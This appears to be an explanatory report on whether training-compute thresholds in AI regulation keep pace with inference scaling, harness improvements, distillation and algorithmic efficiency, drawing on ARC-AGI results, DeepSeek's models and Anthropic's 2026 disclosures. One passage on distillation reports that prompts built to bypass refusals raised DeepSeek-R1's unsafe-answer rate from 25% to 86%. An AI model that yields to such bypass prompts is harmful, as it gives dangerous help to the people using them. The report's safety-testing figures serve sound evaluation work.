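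OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which makes its lead over GPT-4o hard to interpret. The comparison between the two settings doesn't have that problem, because the model was the same in both. A rule based on training compute would have recorded growth by a factor of exactly 1. (The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains.)

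*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a much larger range of 10,000-fold, from o1-mini, then OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, to o3's higher setting. Only a factor of 172 separates o3's two settings. The remaining factor of about 58 separates o1-mini from o3's lower setting, so some of the improvement across the range came from o3 being a better model. The 10,000-fold figure is also rough. It is based on a chart of scores against cost, which a later version of the paper describes as covering three orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold.

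These results are now out of date. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning system scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using an open model and four small data-centre chips for twelve hours. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on it, but only 70.3% with the foundation's standard software. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027.

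### How extra compute helps, and where it stops helping

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, so that it can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. This stops helping when the model needs a fact or method that it doesn't know and can't work out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

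A developer can also run the model many times on one problem and select an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 6% chance of at least one success in 6 attempts, and a 99.997% chance in 1,024. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* cite experiments by Brown and colleagues in which the rate of at least one success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

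But the developer still needs a way to pick the right answer from the attempts. Tests can check computer code, but many problems have no such check, so the developer has to take the most common answer or let another model choose. Suppose the right answer appears in 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. The right answer will sometimes be the most common among six attempts, but almost never among 1,024, so in that case more compute makes the result worse. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, but it presumed that a model evaluated o3's attempts and warned that such evaluations might fail on unfamiliar problems. Even at the higher compute setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles.

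Agents spend inference compute by calling a model repeatedly. An agent takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, so it can learn things it couldn't have worked out by thinking alone. Its progress can stall when later steps build on early mistakes, or when the record of what it has done grows too long for the model to use.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

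Villalobos and Atkinson made the standard estimate of how far training and inference compute can replace each other in 2023. They compared several techniques, including repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They expected a much wider range for problems whose answers are easy to check, possibly including hacking, where a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

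Ord turned this research into a formula, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team wants an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The paper compares how many tokens the best models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his token counts differ only 14-fold.

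Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they did under Chinchilla's recipe, each of the weaker model's tokens takes about a third as much compute. Using fourteen times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times the compute.

The table shows how much more inference compute per problem a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would need to match models trained with more compute. That training compute is a little under a third of the European threshold.

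| Estimate | To replace 10x training compute | To match a 10^25 model | To match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10–100x | 3–11x | 33–1,100x |
| Ord's formula | 27x | 5.6x | 150x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated figure | 25x | 5.4x | 140x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, token counts | 14x | 4x | 58x |

Matching a model at the European threshold would take at most an 11-fold increase on any of these estimates. A user might get that by choosing a longer thinking setting, since extended thinking increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times. The last column is less trustworthy because, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

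The same formula can express a change in inference compute as a capability step. Under Ord's rule, using about seven times as much inference compute has the same effect on capability as a fourfold increase in training compute, the increase at which Anthropic once required new tests.

### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord argued that inference scaling could break AI governance based on training-compute thresholds. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, though his own formula gives about 6 × 10^26. Nobody could afford this for every query, but a person planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

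Ord also saw no easy way to fix this. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model, whereas the current rules are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't work either, because inference uses so much less compute than training. If o3 used 100 billion parameters for each token, which OpenAI has not confirmed, 57 million tokens took about 10^19 FLOP. That is a millionth of 10^25 FLOP, yet compute on this scale halved the failure rate. He suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference, though he admitted this would complicate the rules.

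Plateaus are one reason to doubt the 10,000-fold example, and Ord called them the main limitation. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year examined, and in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. But newer models generally kept improving up to larger token budgets, so next year's models may not plateau where this year's do.

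A better reply is that inference scaling depends on a strong base model. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. He also compared two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier agent benchmark. This is weak evidence because each model had so few thinking settings, but it suggests that small models benefit least from extra tokens on the hardest tasks, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

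Cost is a weaker defence. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money with every use, so Ord expects the burden to last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one widely used set of benchmarks at a given level falls about 73-fold a year, though his estimates vary a lot. At that rate, a $4,560 puzzle would cost about $62 a year later. High prices may delay misuse by a year or two, but they don't limit what a model can do.

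Ord has since softened his position. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), published that October, he says only that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds. He points out that the most capable models will probably still use large amounts of training compute, because models trained with that much compute can also benefit from longer inference. That supports keeping a threshold as a filter, but o3's two settings show that a threshold can't measure how much a single model's capability has increased.

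### Software around the model

Developers can also improve results without further training by changing the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Some of the largest measured gains from harness changes have been on ARC-AGI-3.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% on the benchmark's unpublished games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. One setting preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can continue.

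*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its parameters. The team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher thinking setting and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat but can hardly explain a gain of 82 points.

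The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest thinking setting, scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves its reasoning, it scored 98.6% for about $17,000. At its medium setting, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness but cost more, about $48,000, because it needed more moves to finish the games. If cost is a fair guide to compute, even inference compute would rank these results in the wrong order.

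Games that require a player to remember earlier moves benefit unusually strongly from this kind of software, so other tasks may gain much less. The effect of the software also can't always be separated from the effect of training. Frieder used reinforcement learning for some of his submissions and credits his results to many design, inference and training choices together.

### No legal duty attached to inference

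*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order on AI and the UK's emerging code of practice, but its comparison leaves out California's law. All three use training compute as the trigger, and none attaches a duty to inference. In Europe, inference compute cannot move a model above the training-compute threshold, but the EU's code of practice for models already above it requires developers to account for inference, as Ord notes.

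Ansari examined twenty ways to govern inference directly and found that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models. Checking customers' identities would also be harder for inference than for training, where a few large customers book long computing jobs. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring them raises much greater privacy problems.

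A capability step can therefore happen after release without setting off any compute trigger. The developer may offer a longer thinking setting, or a customer may build a better harness. Neither uses any training compute, so the European one-third rule for modified models wouldn't apply. The original provider must still assess risks continuously if its model is above the EU's training-compute threshold. A test on a fixed schedule, like Anthropic's former six-month timer, would also detect the change if the testers used the new setting or harness.

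Ord recommends testing models with a large inference budget from the start. This would have revealed most of the difference between o3's two settings, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored low even at its maximum thinking setting. Within the same month, people outside OpenAI brought the model close to the human baseline on the public games by changing only the software around it.

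## DeepSeek and distillation: compute that the count leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model that matched GPT-4o on many tests. Its pretraining used a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek achieved this partly by training efficiently and partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute used to train the stronger model improves the new one but is not counted in the new model's total.

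### A strong model at a third of the European line

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which implies about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, but doing that much computation in the reported hours would require a chip several times faster than the H800.

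DeepSeek compared the model with two others before post-training, using the same test setup for all three. The compute figures for the other two come from the 6ND formula.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Loss on varied text (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.1% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
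| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 65.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-High) | 51.3% | 50.3% | 56.8% |

Llama 3.1 405B used almost 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but its loss was only 1% lower and it scored nearly 13 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had by far the highest loss of the three and still beat Llama in mathematics, so loss predicted mathematics scores no better than compute did. Training text probably explains some of this, since DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its own. Llama still led in reading comprehension.

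After post-training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, between GPT-4o (49.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65.0%). It scored lower than both on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 24.9% against GPT-4o's 38.2%. DeepSeek attributed this to devoting more of its training text to Chinese knowledge, and its model beat both on a Chinese version of the test.

### What $5.6 million paid for

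Press coverage often gave the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 as $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 96% of the hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek said the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips.

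The 5,000 hours of post-training also look too few because DeepSeek made the model's reasoning examples with an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) later reported 101,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero alone. If training the internal version took a similar number, DeepSeek can't have included them in the 5,000.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, but by that later figure it used under 4% as many chip-hours. The share of FLOP was probably lower still, because chips usually do fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text.

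### How distillation works, and its three costs

Distillation from a reasoning model such as R1 takes four steps:

1. The developer trains a strong model, the teacher, or gets access to someone else's.
2. The teacher answers a large set of questions, often several times each.
3. A program or another model discards answers that are wrong or hard to read.
4. The developer fine-tunes a second model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

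In an older version of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information, but getting them requires access to the teacher's internal outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

In both versions, the student model learns from every token of a worked solution, which gives it far more information than the right-or-wrong rewards used in reinforcement learning.

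DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It made about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and trained each model on them for two or three passes. The table estimates the three amounts of compute for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Cost | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | about 3.5 × 10^24 |
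| Generating and filtering its answers | up to about 6 × 10^21 |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |

Where DeepSeek reported only chip-hours, these estimates assume the chips ran as fast as in pretraining, which probably makes the estimates too high. Even so, training the teacher took at least 1,400 times as much compute as fine-tuning the student.

There is no obvious way to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. DeepSeek used R1 to train six, and anyone who downloads R1 can use it to train more without adding to the compute spent on training R1 itself. Adding the teacher's compute to a student's can also count the same compute twice. DeepSeek used a version of R1 to train DeepSeek-V3, and it built R1 on V3's pretrained base.

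### Students compared with models that had no teacher

The table shows the six students' scores on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
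| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

At 32 billion parameters, the student beat the model trained without a teacher by 26 points in mathematics and 17 in programming. The student's own training probably also took less compute. The other model's reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 solutions in each. If the solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about three times as much compute as fine-tuning the student.

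Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but only 9 points above chance on the four-option science questions. DeepSeek also found that its older model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote answers about twice as long on a mathematics test after learning from R1, so some of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

DeepSeek built its largest student by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B. The student scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, while Llama had scored 50.5% in Meta's tests. Fine-tuning increased the model's training compute by less than 0.1%, so a company that did this to someone else's model would not become its new provider under the EU's one-third rule. Even counting all the compute used to train the teacher would raise the growth factor only to about 1.55, which is below the factor of two that triggered retesting under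 OpenAI's old policy.

### Synthetic data, reward models and failed experiments

Developers also use models to write text for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer like DeepSeek, used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria.

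Adding a quarter to a model's compute count changes its legal position only if the model is already near a threshold. Suppose pretraining takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data takes a quarter as much again. The EU counts both, which gives 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over its threshold. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have counted only the pretraining, because according to Epoch AI it included only pretraining and post-training compute. Its reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Neither set of rules counts the compute used to train the teacher model.

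Both also leave out reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning when no program can check them. Epoch AI considers these a substantial uncounted investment and notes that OpenAI researchers credited them, together with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. R1's reward model for helpfulness, however, took at most 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, less than 0.01% of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek trained it in one pass over 66,000 pairs of answers, each at most 8,192 tokens long. Companies that have to grade long, open-ended work may use far more compute.

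The compute used in failed experiments is harder to estimate. Guo and colleagues describe trying to reward individual reasoning steps, and trying the kind of tree search that worked for the Go program AlphaGo, but they gave up on both. Reinforcement learning on two smaller models also failed to bring meaningful improvement in mathematics, so the team moved to larger ones. They published no compute figures for any of these experiments. The EU's rules exclude experiments that produce only knowledge, and it would be odd to count them toward one model's compute when the lessons also benefit every later model.

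### The 2026 dispute over American models

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models on a large scale, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). The White House made the same accusation in an April memo, blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

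The two governments discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

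In September the US government went further in a joint security advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of the providers' terms, and call this the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also say that DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 this way.

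Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, however, write that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data. They acknowledge that some pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. For post-training, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names only DeepSeek's own models as sources of examples. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the training data.

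People close to the dispute also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some borrowing also goes the other way. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

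Extraction on the alleged scale, a few billion tokens, could plausibly transfer a good deal of reasoning ability, since DeepSeek used about that much to teach its six students. But it could hardly replace V3's pretraining text, which was more than 3,000 times as large as that set of examples. DeepSeek also showed that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released before o1, when there were no public reasoning models to copy. The model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, though the 7-billion-parameter student, built on a newer base, reached 55.5%.

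Including this compute would not change the total much. If an American model used 100 billion parameters per token, which is only a guess, generating 10 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Whether a student can take the largest step

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that a distilled model needs a teacher model, so distillation follows the frontier, and whoever trains the first model with a new capability will still need a great deal of compute. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest. All six of DeepSeek's distilled models scored below R1 on every test in the table, and DeepSeek concluded that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used answers from o1 to train a Qwen model,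 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and preventing distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese labs much. Blocking access to closed models would not stop labs from distilling open ones such as R1.

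The reply works for a filter meant to find the most advanced models, with some exceptions. A student can overtake its teacher if the developer adds reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left out but expected to help substantially. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. And a company may keep the teacher private, as DeepSeek did with the version of R1 that taught V3, so the public first sees the new ability in the student.

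The reply is much weaker for a filter meant to control a particular danger. Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, distillation can pass it to models far below the threshold, and their developers may not copy the teacher's safeguards. R1 is below the European threshold, and its own safeguards are weak. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, prompts designed to bypass refusals raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25% to 86%, while o1's share under the same prompts was 12%. A separate moderation system cut R1's share to 4%, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without that system.

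## Algorithmic efficiency and the 2026 Claude models trained below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. As methods improve, any fixed compute threshold covers less and less, at a pace that depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, which researchers have been trying to measure since 2020.

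### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and see how much compute later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that won a well-known contest in 2012. They trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each had used by the time it matched AlexNet. The most efficient one, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Progress was faster in translation, where a 2017 system beat one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4 times a year. The method is straightforward, but the study covers only a handful of models on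 a few old tasks.

Nobody can retrain hundreds of language models this way, so Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate statistically. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law with time added. In simplified form:

L = E + A / (N × a^t)^α + B / (D × b^t)^β

As in the Chinchilla formula, L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The new terms are t, the number of years since the start of the data, and a and b, the factors by which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective every year. A model built t years later can reach the same loss with a^t times fewer parameters and b^t times fewer tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the yearly gain in efficiency, g, is a × b. If a were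 1.5 and b were 1.8, g would be 2.7.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI research, quotes their estimate as 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That puts g at about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and later writers often round it to 3. The version of the study published at NeurIPS has a much wider interval, around 2 to 22 months, which would put g anywhere from 1.5 to 64. The estimate is uncertain partly because training runs grew almost every year while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues attributed more of the total improvement to growth in compute than to better methods.

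*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used capability scores instead of loss and distinguished two meanings of "algorithmic progress": the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability, and the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. For a legal threshold, the first determines when a smaller developer can match an earlier leading model, and the second determines how good a model can get while staying just under the threshold. Models far apart in time remain hard to compare with any score, and *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that no single benchmark faithfully compares models at drastically different levels.

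### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the share of compute a better method saves can vary with size, although all of these estimates are usually read as though it were constant.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. It uses ablations, experiments that remove one innovation at a time to measure how much efficiency is lost. At small scale, the main innovations of the period explained less than a tenfold gain. Based on the published literature, the paper estimates that innovations it didn't test added a further factor of less than ten. Together these account for a gain of under 100-fold, or at most 1.5 times a year, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

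Comparing methods across a range of scales revealed most of the missing efficiency gain. Switching from older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, to transformers improved efficiency only a little in small models but a great deal in large ones.

Suppose that a new design is no more efficient than the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It is then 4 times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP and 16 times as efficient at 10^24. A company training at 10^24 FLOP with the new design matches a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one, while a university training at 10^22 matches only 4 × 10^22. If the company's compute then grows fourfold in a year, its measured efficiency rises by another factor of 1.5 without any new invention. So some of the algorithmic progress in the standard estimates comes from larger training runs.

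Very small developers can't assume that the savings reported for frontier models will apply to them, which is reassuring. But the gains are large at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so there is little reassurance about thresholds set at those levels. The *Rosetta Stone* study couldn't check this effect of scale on recent models because it had too few starting models spread over different amounts of compute.

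### What is known about 2026

Tadepalli found that published estimates of the rate of algorithmic efficiency progress, an input to his model, differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates for any of his other inputs.

The best recent data are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress.

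The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't show algorithmic efficiency, because they were published without the compute used to reach them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. If g was 3, OpenAI could have reached that loss the second time with about a twentieth of the compute. If its pretraining methods hadn't improved, it would have needed as much compute as before, and the chart would look the same. Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small.

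### What progress does to a fixed line

Suppose a law sets a threshold T because models trained with that much compute are about as capable as its authors are willing to leave unexamined. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then t years later a developer can reach the same capability with

T / g^t

The table applies this to 10^26 FLOP, using the ends of the narrower interval from Ho and colleagues as the low and high cases.

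| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6.3 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

After three years the low and high cases differ by a factor of 43. In the low case, 10^26 FLOP is still a reasonable guide to what the threshold was meant to capture. In the high case, a model trained with somewhat less compute than Chinchilla would qualify, which is hard to believe. The wider interval can be narrowed for the same reason, since a g of 64 would lower the figure to 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

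After 2.1 years at the middle rate, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as one that previously required 10^27. A legislature would therefore have to divide its threshold by ten about every two years to keep covering models of the same capability. Anthropic has recommended one such cut, to 10^25, since June 2026.

The cost of training a model to a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware provides about 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, on top of roughly threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. Together these cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or 59 over three years. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. Three years later,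 the same capability would cost about $1.2 million to train.

These figures don't include reasoning training. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training is worth a factor of ten, which would lower the middle figure after three years from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^23.

The second meaning of algorithmic progress implies slower gains below a threshold. Judging by GPT-4.5, ten times the pretraining compute adds around 10 points to a capability index. At that rough rate, a developer that stays just below a threshold gains about 5 points a year from better methods when g is 3, 2.6 points at the low rate, and 8 at the high rate. The best models have been improving by about 14 points a year, so perhaps a third of recent progress could have happened below the threshold with no growth in compute, before counting reasoning training.

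An average rate also hides large differences between companies. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, came within 1% of its loss with a twelfth of the compute. At threefold gains a year, a factor of 12 is more than two years of progress. Some of that gap comes from Meta's choice to train a dense model, whereas DeepSeek used a mixture of experts. But a regulator who sets a compute threshold based on the average developer's efficiency will be years late in covering the most efficient developer's models.

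### Claude models below the threshold

Anthropic believes it is such a developer. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less. He added that compute had tracked frontier progress less well than people expected, and that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms, not only from more compute. He acknowledged that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

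McCandlish gave no total for any single model and said little about how Anthropic counted. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, but it isn't clear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or the earlier training of models whose parameters Anthropic reused, as an EU total would.

He didn't name the models either. In a reply to backslashN's post, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, probably including Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR had put at about 12 hours. He thought the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more, with perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covered Anthropic's best models but not the tier just below them. He also suggested that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the larger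 Mythos 5. In that case, some of what looks like algorithmic efficiency is distillation, and the compute behind it is counted in Mythos 5's total.

These are guesses, and they are hard to get right. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's likely chips and prices. That is at least three times too high for any of those models covered by McCandlish's statement. The error may be partly because Nesov assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic, in which a chip performs more operations per second. He now thinks 16-bit is more likely. Outsiders can estimate training compute from hardware only if they know which hardware the developer used, how long it ran and at what numerical precision.

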